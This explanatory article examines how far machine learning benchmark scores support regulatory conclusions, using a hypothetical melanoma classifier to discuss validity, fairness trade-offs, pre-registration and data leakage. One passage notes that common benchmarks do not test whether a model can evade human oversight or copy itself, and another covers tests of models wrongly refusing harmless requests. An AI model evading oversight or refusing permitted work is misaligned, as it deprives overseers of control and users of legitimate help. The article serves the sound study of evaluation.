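# Machine learning benchmarks: how reliable they are, and how to verify that AI systems meet safety and fairness requirements

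## How a test score becomes evidence that a requirement is met

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn tasks from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A machine learning benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems or judge a single one. Researchers built benchmarks to find out which of several methods worked best, but lawmakers, regulators and buyers now use them too. Laws, technical standards and contracts increasingly require AI systems to be accurate, safe or fair, and the usual evidence that a system meets these requirements is a test score. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that decisions about compliance, risk category and permission to deploy now rest partly on such scores, so flaws in a benchmark make those decisions less reliable.

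This evidence is used in conformity assessment, the procedure by which a manufacturer or an outside body shows that a product meets legal requirements. Medical devices already go through it, and the EU's AI Act extends it to high-risk AI systems.

### The parts of a test

A developer divides examples with known answers into training data, which the program learns from, and a test set, which the developer uses only to estimate how well the program will do on new cases. The separation matters because a program could memorise every training example with its answer, score 100% on those examples, and still fail on new ones.

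A metric is a rule that turns a system's outputs on a test set into a number. The most familiar metric is accuracy, the share of items the system gets right. A baseline is the method, system or human performance that evaluators compare the result to.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives the standard conditions under which a test score is informative beyond the test itself. The metric assigns an error to each item, such as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and the average over the test set is the empirical error. Users care about the expected error, which is the average the system would reach over an endless supply of new cases from the same source. The empirical error is a sound estimate of the expected error if the system is independent of the test items (which rules out training on them), the items are independent random draws from one population,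 and there are enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice. But all versions concern new cases from the same source, so they don't justify applying the estimate to a different hospital or camera.

### A skin-cancer classifier

A hypothetical manufacturer has developed a classifier, a program that sorts photographs of skin lesions into melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) and everything else. The requirement is that it find at least 90% of melanomas overall, among patients with lighter skin, and among patients with darker skin. The metric is therefore sensitivity, the share of true cases that a system finds, and 90% is the acceptance threshold, the value the metric must reach for the requirement to count as met. The test set has 5,000 images, 400 of which show a melanoma.

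| Patients | Melanomas in the test set | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 360 | 340 | 20 | 94.4% |
| Darker skin | 40 | 36 | 4 | 90.0% |
| All | 400 | 376 | 24 | 94.0% |

The classifier seems to pass on every line, though in darker skin it has nothing to spare.

That "pass" came from a series of steps, most of which involved a human decision. Someone turned the requirement that the device detect skin cancer reliably into the testable claim that it finds at least 90% of melanomas, overall and in each group. Someone chose the images and the metric that make up the test. Running the classifier on the images produced a score. An assessor then compared the score with the threshold and reached a verdict.

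An error at any of these links can produce a false pass, which accepts a system that does not meet the requirement, or a false fail, which rejects one that does. If the claim omits early melanomas, the classifier can satisfy it while missing the cancers that doctors most need to catch. The test is easier than a family doctor's practice if the photographs come from a specialist clinic with good lighting, and harder if the clinic contributed only its puzzling cases. A single wrong label could also change the result, because finding 35 of 40 melanomas in darker skin instead of 36 gives 87.5%, which is a fail. An assessor who takes 36 out of 40 as proof of a 90% rate among all future patients makes a mistake at the last link, even if the earlier links are sound.

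One weak inference between a test score and a conclusion can undermine the conclusion, even if the other inferences are strong. Freiesleben and Zezulka, borrowing a comparison from the theory of educational testing, liken these inferences to the spans of a bridge and advise evaluators to look for the weakest span first. Their procedure is to state the intended conclusion, list the conditions it depends on, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For the classifier, the narrowed conclusion might be that it "finds at least 90% of melanomas in photographs taken with this type of camera in clinics like these".

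### Internal and external validity

Researchers had identified many of the weaknesses in benchmark evidence before regulators took an interest. In *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 papers that examined how particular areas of machine learning evaluate their methods, from computer vision and translation to recommender systems. The fields differ a great deal in their data and algorithms, but the problems reported were much the same.

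Their taxonomy is based on a distinction between a task and a learning problem. A task is an abstract aim, such as recognising melanoma. A learning problem is one dataset with one metric, such as a particular set of 5,000 images scored by sensitivity. A benchmark is a learning problem that people treat as an indicator of progress on a task. A result has internal validity if it is sound for the benchmark that produced it, and external validity if it carries over to other data or to real use.

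Liao and colleagues placed four kinds of failure under internal validity. The first is variation in implementation, where two laboratories run nominally the same method or metric and get different numbers. For example, BLEU, a widely used metric for machine translation, depends on settings that papers often leave unstated. Changing them can move a score by as much as 1.8 points, while the gap between first and second place on one translation leaderboard was 0.14. The second is faulty construction of the test set: wrong labels, too few items, or data leakage, in which the model receives information it would not have in real use. The third is unfair comparison with weak baselines. The fourth is overfitting from reuse of a test set, which happens when researchers tune their methods to the same test items year after year until the scores reflect those items more than the task. However, studies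 of several popular benchmarks, and of more than 100 competitions on the platform Kaggle, found little or no such overfitting, although most of that work dealt with classification.

External validity fails when the dataset or metric is a poor stand-in for the task, or when people treat a model's win over humans on one learning problem as proof that it is better at the task. The best-known example involves image classifiers trained to recognise a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The classifiers scored well, but most of the training images that showed the condition also showed a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat it, and the classifiers had learned to look for the tube. When images with drains were removed, performance fell by over 20% on clinically relevant subsets. Patients with drains have already been diagnosed, so they do not need a classifier to find the collapsed lung. The calculations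 in the original test may all have been correct, so checking them would not have exposed the fault.

Liao and colleagues also drew a random sample of machine learning papers from 2016 to 2021. Of the 103 they could use, more than 65% tested on three datasets or fewer, which makes it hard to notice when a result does not transfer to other data. The 107 papers they reviewed were not a random sample, since a paper that examines a field's evaluations usually has a fault to report. The agreement among those papers is good evidence that the same mistakes recur across fields, but poor evidence of how likely any given score is to be wrong.

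That review appeared before the public release of today's chatbots, and it dealt with research papers, where the issue was whether a new method improved on old ones. In 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, extended the critique to safety and regulation. It reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later, and grouped their criticisms under nine headings. Some of the criticisms, such as careless data collection, would have been familiar in 2021. Others concern the people around the benchmark: companies that use scores for marketing, developers who game the tests, and a research culture in which a benchmark becomes standard because many papers cite it.

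Much of their review concerns construct validity, which is whether a test measures the quality it is said to measure, such as safety or fairness. Unlike sensitivity to melanoma, harmlessness and lack of bias are not definite quantities. The review cites an analysis of four fairness benchmarks for language systems, which found that the makers of the benchmarks had not clearly defined terms like "stereotype". It also cites a comparison of medical benchmarks with the needs clinicians had stated. Most of the benchmarks did not meet those needs, and none existed for the tasks clinicians wanted most urgently. Basic documentation was often missing too. In another study, only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with scripts that would let an outsider reproduce the results.

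Eriksson and colleagues conclude that quantitative benchmarks cannot at present be the only or main source of the assurances that policymakers ask for. Their sample has the same slant as the earlier one, because they deliberately searched for papers mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, discusses their review alongside a more systematic study that points to the same conclusion. In that study, Bean and colleagues screened 46,114 articles and examined 445 benchmarks in detail. They found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever items are easy to get, and that many had contested or unclear definitions of what they measured. *EvalSafetyGap* also warns that a benchmark can return the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is supposed to cover.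 For AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps on their own, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a consistent difference between what benchmarks suggest they can do and what they do reliably in real work.

### Ranking systems and deciding about one

Benchmarks served machine learning well despite their many recorded faults, partly because researchers used them to answer an easier question than the one regulators ask. By the late 1980s DARPA, the American defence research agency, had spent decades funding research that promised a great deal, and it needed a way to tell whether anyone was making progress. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, it settled on giving all teams the same problem and the same public data, then scoring them on data that none had seen. This method shows which team is ahead, but it was never meant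 to show whether the leading system is good enough to use in a hospital.

In educational testing, a norm-referenced test compares a candidate with other candidates, while a criterion-referenced test, such as a driving test, compares the candidate with a fixed standard of what is sufficient. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, classes ordinary AI benchmarking as norm-referenced and urges a move to criterion-referenced tests, but acknowledges that this requires a much better understanding of the property being tested.

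A bias that shifts every system's score equally can change whether a system passes a test, but not which of two systems scores higher. If *q* is a system's true quality and *b* is the bias, the difference between two systems' scores is (*q*₁ + *b*) − (*q*₂ + *b*), and *b* cancels out. A pass or fail decision depends on whether *q* + *b* reaches the threshold, so *b* still affects the result. Suppose the photographs in the skin-cancer test are easier than those doctors will take, and every classifier scores five points higher on the test than in practice. The manufacturer can still use the test to choose the better of two prototypes. But the classifier that scored 94% will find only 89% of melanomas in use, and 85% in darker skin, so it does not meet the requirement.

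In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had used for about a decade. They returned to the original image sources, repeated the original selection and labelling as closely as they could, and ran existing models on the new images. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. One CIFAR-10 model fell from 95.9% to 89.7% but rose from sixteenth place to fourteenth. If a contract had required 90% accuracy, this model would have passed comfortably on the old test and narrowly failed on the new one, though the 95% confidence interval for the new result (the range of true rates compatible with it) ran from 88.3% to 91.0%. According to the straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted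 to their CIFAR-10 results, a model needed about 96.3% on the old images to reach 90% on the new ones.

Scores on the new test seem to have fallen because its images were slightly harder. Choosing only the easiest candidate images brought scores back almost exactly to their level on the old ImageNet test. Researchers tuning their models to the old test was probably not the cause, because the newest models should then have lost the most accuracy, and they lost the least. Neither test set is clearly the correct one, so whether a model met a required score would have depended on small choices in how people cleaned the data.

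Recent tests of AI agents show the same pattern with other sources of bias. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three language models grade the work of nine AI models on 178 requests from real users of a scientific assistant. A grade of 8 out of 10 meant that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits. The judges broadly agreed on the ranking, except for first place, but zero, one or two systems reached 8 depending on the judge. No human graded any of the work, so it is not known which judge applied this standard correctly. The researchers work for the company that runs the assistant, but not for those that made the models. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday digital tasks, the cutoff had a similar effect. Agents passed 53.86% of runs with a passing score of 75%, 31.72% at 85% and 7.38% at 95%. The ranking stayed nearly the same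 between cutoffs of 75% and 90%.

Rankings also have limits, and the stability that Recht and colleagues found belongs to an earlier period. According to an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, rankings rather than scores are the main scientific product of benchmarks, but this will probably not last. Language models train on much of the internet, so one may outrank a better model because it has seen more material like the test. On benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding weak models to the comparison can change the order at the top. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that a different mix of test items can also reverse which of two models ranks higher. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) finds that close ranks often do not support naming a winner.

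Even a perfectly stable ranking of classifiers is of little use in a conformity assessment, because the best one can still miss too many cancers. The assessor needs a threshold, but *Reality Check* (2025) observes that benchmarks rarely define what performance would be adequate for a given use, even though they feed into minimum requirements. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) therefore proposes separating two tasks that current practice tends to mix. The first is to set and publish an acceptable probability of failure, which is a value judgement that somebody has to make. The second is to check whether a system stays below that figure, which is an engineering task and can give a definite pass or fail only once the figure has been published.

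## Turning a requirement into something that can be tested

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy", but it names neither a level nor a way to measure it. Someone has to choose both before a system can pass or fail. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into four choices: selecting metrics, balancing them, measuring them on representative data, and setting the acceptance threshold. Each of these seemingly technical choices also determines which errors are tolerable and who will suffer them. The paper's example is a melanoma detector, so its argument applies directly to the hypothetical skin-cancer classifier.

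### Selecting metrics

In the Act, "accuracy" means how well a system does the job it was built for. In machine learning, it usually means the share of items the system gets right, which can be misleading. The classifier's test set has 5,000 images, 4,600 of which show no melanoma. A program that ignores the photograph and always answers "benign" is 92% accurate on this set but detects no melanomas. Its accuracy would be even higher if the disease were rarer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite an app advertised as 99.8% accurate at detecting melanoma, and point out that a program that never reported a melanoma could score about as well in the general population.

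A useful classifier can even score lower than the useless program. Suppose the hypothetical classifier finds 376 of the 400 melanomas, as before, but wrongly flags 10% of the benign lesions, which is 460. It then classifies 4,516 images correctly, or 90.3%.

Accuracy produces this result because it counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary examination and some anxiety, while a missed melanoma can leave a cancer untreated. An evaluator could weight the errors by counting each missed melanoma as *U* false alarms. The weighted errors then total 24*U* + 460 for the classifier and 400*U* for the always-benign program, so the classifier does better when *U* is above about 1.22, and few doctors would set it lower. But choosing any value for *U* assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a clinic, and Uberti-Bona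 Marin and colleagues note that this assumption is ethically controversial.

The manufacturer's requirement avoids the problem by using only sensitivity, but a program that calls every lesion a melanoma would also meet it. That program would have a sensitivity of 100% in every group and would send every patient to a dermatologist. The requirement therefore needs a second metric that measures false alarms. This could be the false-positive rate, which is the share of benign lesions that the classifier flags (here 10%). Another option is the predictive value, also called precision, which is the share of flagged lesions that are melanomas (here 376 of 836, or 45%).

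### Balancing them

With two metrics, someone must decide how much of one to give up for the other. A common shortcut is to merge them into one score. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, an average that is low if either is low. The classifier's F1 score is 0.61. A rival that found only 240 of the 400 melanomas but raised just 149 false alarms would also score 0.61. An assessor who saw only the F1 scores would not know that the rival missed 136 more cancers.

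Weighted versions of the score can favour sensitivity, but the weight has a non-linear effect, so an outsider cannot easily work out from it how many false alarms the developer would accept to find one more melanoma. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore see advantages in reporting the metrics separately. Setting a threshold for each metric still involves a value judgement, but the judgement is easier to see. For example, a doctor or a patient group can dispute a requirement to find at least 90% of melanomas and flag at most 15% of benign lesions.

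### Measuring on representative data

Test data can be representative only of a particular population, and a result that is correct for one population can be far off for another. Melanomas make up 8% of the classifier's test set. If they made up 1% of the lesions that family doctors photograph, and the classifier's sensitivity and false-positive rate stayed the same, its predictive value would fall from 45% to about 9%, and about ten out of eleven alarms would be false.

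The people in a dataset may also differ from those who will use the system. TIMIT, an influential speech-recognition dataset first released in 1988, contains recordings of 630 speakers. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) reports that 578 of them were white and 26 Black, and that most worked for Texas Instruments. A good average score on such data is very weak evidence that a system understands Black speakers well.

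The usual remedy is stratified sampling, in which the developer draws the test set so that chosen characteristics appear in fixed proportions. Each added characteristic divides the data further. Splitting the 40 melanomas in darker skin by sex and into two age bands would leave ten in each group even if they were evenly spread. Developers often settle for matching the proportions of each characteristic separately, so the test set can have the correct shares of women and of patients with darker skin but hardly any women with darker skin. The choice of characteristics therefore determines which groups of patients the test can reveal errors for.

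### Setting the threshold

A classifier that just meets a threshold of 90% sensitivity misses one melanoma in ten. Whether that is tolerable depends on what would happen without the classifier. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that it should outperform dermatologists if it replaces their yearly check of high-risk patients. If it only supports family doctors, who would otherwise rely on their own judgement, a lower level may be enough. Outperforming dermatologists could mean doing better than the average dermatologist or better than the best one. If nobody performed the task before, there is no human performance to compare with, so the provider has to argue directly about how much harm is acceptable.

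Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the coming European standards to cover how providers choose, measure and document their metrics, but to let providers, and ultimately the authorities, decide which values are acceptable. Standards bodies usually avoid hard value judgements, and experts do not agree on acceptable error rates across so many uses.

The manufacturer's threshold also reflects a choice about fairness. It requires the classifier to detect at least 90% of melanomas in each group, but not to perform equally well across groups. The classifier passes, although it misses 10% of melanomas in darker skin and only 5.6% in lighter skin. It would fail if fairness meant equal performance for everyone.

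### Three meanings of equal treatment

Comparing accuracy between groups can mislead for the same reason that overall accuracy does. Barocas and colleagues give the example of Adult, a dataset from the 1994 American census that is popular in fairness research, in which the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. A standard model is about 85% accurate overall, 91% accurate for Black people and nearly 93% for women. Almost all the Black people and women in the data earned less than the cutoff, so "no" was nearly always the right answer for them. Their higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model favours these groups, which usually fare worse.

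Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness metrics. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines the ones at the centre of most disputes. One is equal selection rates, which means that the system selects the same share of each group. This suits hiring, where the law may require it, and regulators often check it with the impact ratio. It suits melanoma detection poorly, because the disease is rarer in people with darker skin, and flagging equal shares would cause more false alarms in one group or more missed cancers in the other.

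Equal error rates mean that the system misses the same share of true cases in every group and wrongly flags the same share of non-cases in every group. Equal predictive value means that a flag is equally likely to be correct whichever group the person belongs to.

Equal error rates and equal predictive value both sound like minimum conditions of fairness, and a well-known dispute arose over a system that met only one of them. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally predictive for both groups. Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County,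 Florida, confirmed both findings and showed that they were connected.

### Why the metrics conflict

The connection depends on the base rate, the share of a group that has the condition or goes on to reoffend. For example, two groups of 1,000 people might have base rates of 50% and 20%, and a test might have a sensitivity and predictive value of 80% in each group.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
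|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 500 | 200 |
| True cases found (80% of them) | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone flagged (80% of them rightly) | 500 | 200 |
| False alarms | 100 | 40 |
| People without the condition | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A healthy person in the first group is four times as likely to receive a false alarm, although the designer treated the groups identically on the other two measures. No better algorithm could avoid this while keeping those two measures at 80%, because the arithmetic leaves no freedom. With *p* for the base rate, PPV for the predictive value and FPR for the false-positive rate, Chouldechova's equation, written in terms of sensitivity, is

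FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity.

If two groups have the same predictive value and sensitivity but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the test makes no false alarms. Forcing the false-positive rate to 20% in both groups would make their predictive values differ instead. At a sensitivity of 80%, the second group would have 160 true alarms and 160 false ones, so its predictive value would drop to 50%.

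In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal predictive value was bound to have unequal error rates. Chouldechova shows that unequal error rates can still lead to heavier penalties for one group when courts punish high-risk defendants more severely, and she stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Recorded reoffending also depends on whom the police arrest, so the base rates may themselves be biased.

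*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result about three conditions for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. The first, calibration, requires that in each group about 30% of the people who receive a score of 0.3 are true cases, and likewise for every other score. The second requires that true cases receive the same average score in both groups, and the third requires that people who are not true cases also receive the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

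A short calculation shows why. In a group with base rate *p*, let *y* be the average score of the true cases and *x* the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes the group's average score equal *p*, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, or (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*). If *x* and *y* are the same in two groups with different base rates, the equation can hold for both only when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means the system scores every true case 1 and everyone else 0.

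These theorems concern exact equality, which requirements seldom need. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) argues that practitioners often accept differences of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points. Through analysis and experiments on five real datasets, the paper finds that with such tolerances many models could satisfy several supposedly incompatible criteria at once, even when base rates differ moderately.

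Suppose the base rates are 50% in one group and 40% in another. A test could have a predictive value of 82.5% and a sensitivity of 77.5% in the first group, and a predictive value of 77.5% and a sensitivity of 82.5% in the second. The equation then gives false-positive rates of 16.4% and 16.0%, so no measure differs by more than five points between the groups. If the second group's base rate is 20% instead, the false-positive rates are 16.4% and 6.0%, and the requirements conflict again because the gap is 10.4 points.

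Kleinberg and colleagues proved that approximate fairness requires data that come approximately close to one of their two exceptions. Within that limit, Bell and colleagues show that approximate fairness can still be achievable in useful cases. The practical step for someone writing a requirement is to look up the base rates and decide on a tolerance before demanding several kinds of equality. Choosing the tolerance is another value judgement, because it determines how much inequality the worse-off group must accept.

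### Whether the test measures the right thing

So far, the right answer to each test item has been a matter of fact. For example, a biopsy can show whether a lesion was a melanoma. No similar check can show whether a chatbot is safe, so a safety test also needs evidence of construct validity, which means that it measures the quality it is meant to measure. The term comes from psychology, where a quality such as intelligence is called a construct.

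*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) sets out the main kinds of evidence that a test is valid. Test items should cover the whole construct, not only the parts that are easy to score. Scores should agree with an outside measure, such as how the system performs in real use. They should also agree more closely with other tests of the same construct than with tests of different constructs.

Makers of benchmarks often provide little of this evidence. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the review of 445 language-model benchmarks mentioned earlier, 29 experts coded articles from six leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and benchmarks for qualities such as harmlessness tended to have contested definitions. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity,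 and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences. Neither limitation is likely to overturn the finding that weak definitions and missing statistics are common.

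Incomplete coverage of the construct is a particular problem when a regulator uses a benchmark built for research as evidence. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which lists 13 capabilities and nine tendencies that matter for the gravest risks. A language model sorted the questions, after the researchers had checked it against expert labels for 597 questions. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up. Across all six benchmarks, 17 questions dealt with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and five with autonomy. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research, three capabilities central to fears of losing control of AI.

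Caban overstates this result by citing it as covering all public benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues chose six mostly general benchmarks, leaving out coding tests and the specialised evaluations that developers commission from outside groups. Their result shows that a developer could report high scores on famous benchmarks without having tested for loss of control, but not that nobody tests for it. Coverage may also be weaker than it looks in the well-covered areas, because the study counted ordinary factual questions as tests of whether a model makes things up, on the grounds that a wrong answer is a false statement.

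Counting questions by topic also relies on what the questions appear to be about. According to Prandi and colleagues, 96.4% of the questions on discrimination came from a single benchmark, BBQ. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, but it may also just reason badly.

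*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested that possibility by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure the same quality, they should rank the models in a similar order. The ranking from BBQ's accuracy score was closer to those from the reasoning benchmarks than to those from the other bias benchmarks. BBQ has a separate bias score, but companies more often report the accuracy score, which was often the only bias result given in recent commercial releases.

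The problem goes beyond BBQ. Benchmarks for bias, for refusing harmful requests and for detecting unsafe content often agreed only weakly with others of the same kind, and some pairs ranked models in opposite orders. The way benchmarks scored answers sometimes predicted their agreement better than what they were supposed to measure. Some benchmarks did better. For example, results on OR-Bench, which tests whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests, resembled results on other tests of that fault much more than results on tests of general ability.

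Weak agreement between benchmarks could mean that they measure safety poorly, or that safety consists of several largely unrelated qualities. Desai and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish between these explanations. In either case, if a contract requires only a good score on "a recognised bias benchmark", the supplier could choose one on which its model happens to do well.

### Fixing the choices before the test

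A manufacturer who makes these choices after seeing the results can find many ways to pass. Suppose the classifier had found 35 of the 40 melanomas in darker skin (87.5%). The manufacturer could decide that 85% was a more realistic threshold for a small group. It could stop reporting darker skin separately and give only the overall sensitivity, 93.8%. Or it could lower the classifier's decision cutoff, the score above which it labels a lesion a melanoma, until it found one more. Each change could be defensible if proposed before the test. After the test, the manufacturer is fitting the standard to the result, and adjusting the cutoff also uses the test images as training data.

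This freedom is more dangerous because test results vary by chance. A classifier that finds 85% of melanomas in darker skin over the long run has about a 26% chance of finding at least 36 in a random sample of 40. If the manufacturer could run three independent tests of that size and report the best, the chance of a false pass would rise to 60%. Switching between metrics on one test set also raises the chance, but by less, because the results overlap.

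The remedy is pre-registration, or recording the plan before seeing the results. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) proposes two stages. Before training, researchers write down what they want to predict and how they will construct the test data. After training, but before the test, they record the details of the finished model and state whether they have already had access to the test data. They may revise the original plan between the two stages to correct early mistakes. For a conformity assessment, the record should also contain the metrics, the groups, the tolerances and the acceptance thresholds. If the test shows that a metric was badly chosen, the manufacturer can change it, but should disclose the first result and test again on new data.

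### Whether one number can be enough

Critics object that no single number can capture safety or fairness. The impossibility results largely support them on fairness, since a system can be equal by one reasonable measure and unequal by another. On safety, one problem is that many benchmarks count failures without weighing how severe the harm is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

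A pass rate also doesn't measure how often a danger comes up. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the frequency of such requests in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. The rates are similar, but hateful requests were nearly three times as common in real conversations. By this estimate, out of every 100,000 requests, the model would fail to refuse roughly one about self-harm and seven involving hate or toxicity. The estimate assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as those in the benchmark.

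The objection is much weaker against a set of narrow tests, each with its own threshold. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the HarmBench benchmark, suggests that validity becomes manageable when researchers test one component of safety, such as a model's tendency to decline harmful requests, rather than safety as a whole. Broader claims need stronger evidence, according to earlier work cited in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026). Failing a single narrow test can also be enough to reject a system, as a sensitivity of zero is for the always-benign program. Passing every test is weaker evidence, because the tests don't cover dangers that nobody thought of, and 81% of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed tested only for known risks.

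Separate thresholds also prevent good results for one group from making up for bad results for another. If the classifier had found only 30 of the 40 melanomas in darker skin, its overall sensitivity would still have been 92.5%. Only the separate threshold for those patients would have shown that it missed a quarter of their melanomas.

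## Keeping test data separate from training data

Fixing the test plan in advance helps little if the classifier has already learned something about the test images. This is one form of data leakage, which *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) traces to how people collect, sample or process data. These steps can accidentally create a link between a model's inputs and the right answers. The model then relies on that link, which is missing in real use, so its test score is usually too high.

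They sort leakage into eight types in three families. The hypothetical skin-cancer classifier could suffer from any of them.

| Family | Type | How it could happen with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No clean separation | No test set | The manufacturer scores the classifier on its own training photographs |
| | Preprocessing on all the data | Averages that include test patients fill the gaps in the training records |
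| | Feature selection on all the data | The manufacturer picks the image measurements that best separate melanomas from benign lesions in the whole collection |
| | Duplicates | One photograph sits in both sets under two file names |
| Illegitimate features | Inputs that give away the answer | Doctors inked a circle around lesions they suspected, and the classifier looks for ink |
| Wrong test population | Test data older than training data | The manufacturer trains on photographs from 2026 and tests on some from 2024 |
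| | Related cases in both sets | Different photographs of one patient fall on both sides |
| | Biased sampling | The test omits lesions that pathologists disagreed about |

### No clean separation

The crudest error is to set no test data aside and score a model on its training examples, which it may have memorised. Leakage through the selection of features (the measurements a model uses as inputs) is harder to notice, because the developer does set some data aside for testing. Suppose a laboratory has brain scans of 40 people, half of them ill, and takes 10,000 yes-or-no measurements from each scan, none of them related to the illness. By luck alone, about 11 will agree with the diagnosis in at least 30 of the 40 people. If the laboratory picks those 11 and only then sets ten people aside as a test set, the measurements will seem to work on the test set too, because they were chosen partly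 for fitting those ten people. On new patients they will do no better than chance. Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues (2023), in *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines*, report that leaky feature selection led to the retraction of a study that had claimed 91% accuracy in predicting suicidality among young people from brain scans.

Preprocessing means preparing data for a model, for example by rescaling measurements or filling in missing ones. If it uses the whole dataset, it leaks information from the test data into the training data. Only 8% of the lesions in the classifier's test set are melanomas, and a developer with similarly unbalanced data might copy the melanoma images several times to train the model on enough of them. If the developer makes the copies before splitting the data, some of the same melanoma images will end up in both the training and test sets.

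### Illegitimate features

Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. A patient who takes these drugs has almost certainly been diagnosed already, so the prediction is trivial and useless. In the earlier X-ray example, chest drains revealed a collapsed lung in the same way.

No general rule identifies such features, which is why this family has only one type. A list of a patient's drugs may be a good input for predicting a stroke. Judging each input takes knowledge of medicine more than of programming. The developer has to ask whether the input will be available when the model is used, and whether someone who had it would still need the prediction.

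### A test set from the wrong population

A test can measure the wrong thing even if the training and test sets share no items. For example, one study of autism diagnosis left out borderline cases. Those are often the hardest to diagnose, so a test without them makes the model look better than it would be in a clinic.

A similar problem arises when related cases appear in both the training and test sets. Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"*, examined a system meant to let drones recognise the gestures of people who need rescue. Its developers had reported over 99% accuracy. They had filmed six people and randomly assigned 90% of the frames to training and 10% to testing. Six people cannot be divided in those proportions, so the same people had to appear in both sets. Because the test included no new people, it did not measure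 how well the system would recognise the gestures of the strangers a rescue drone meets.

Varga also saw two warning signs in the published results. The model hardly ever confused one gesture with another, and its accuracy was slightly higher on the test frames than on the training frames throughout. The second sign is weaker evidence than it seems, because some techniques deliberately handicap a model during training and can produce the same pattern. The decisive evidence is the arithmetic of the split, which proves that the test could not measure performance on new people. It does not show how far accuracy would fall for them.

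The skin-cancer classifier has this fault too. An auditor compares the patient identifiers in the training and test sets and finds that 120 of the 360 test melanomas in lighter skin come from patients who also have photographs in the training data. The photographs are different, so a search for duplicate files had missed the overlap. The classifier detected 119 of these 120 melanomas.

| Melanomas in the test set | Number | Found | Sensitivity |
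|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin, patients also in the training data | 120 | 119 | 99.2% |
| Lighter skin, new patients | 240 | 221 | 92.1% |
| Darker skin, new patients | 40 | 36 | 90.0% |
| All new patients | 280 | 257 | 91.8% |

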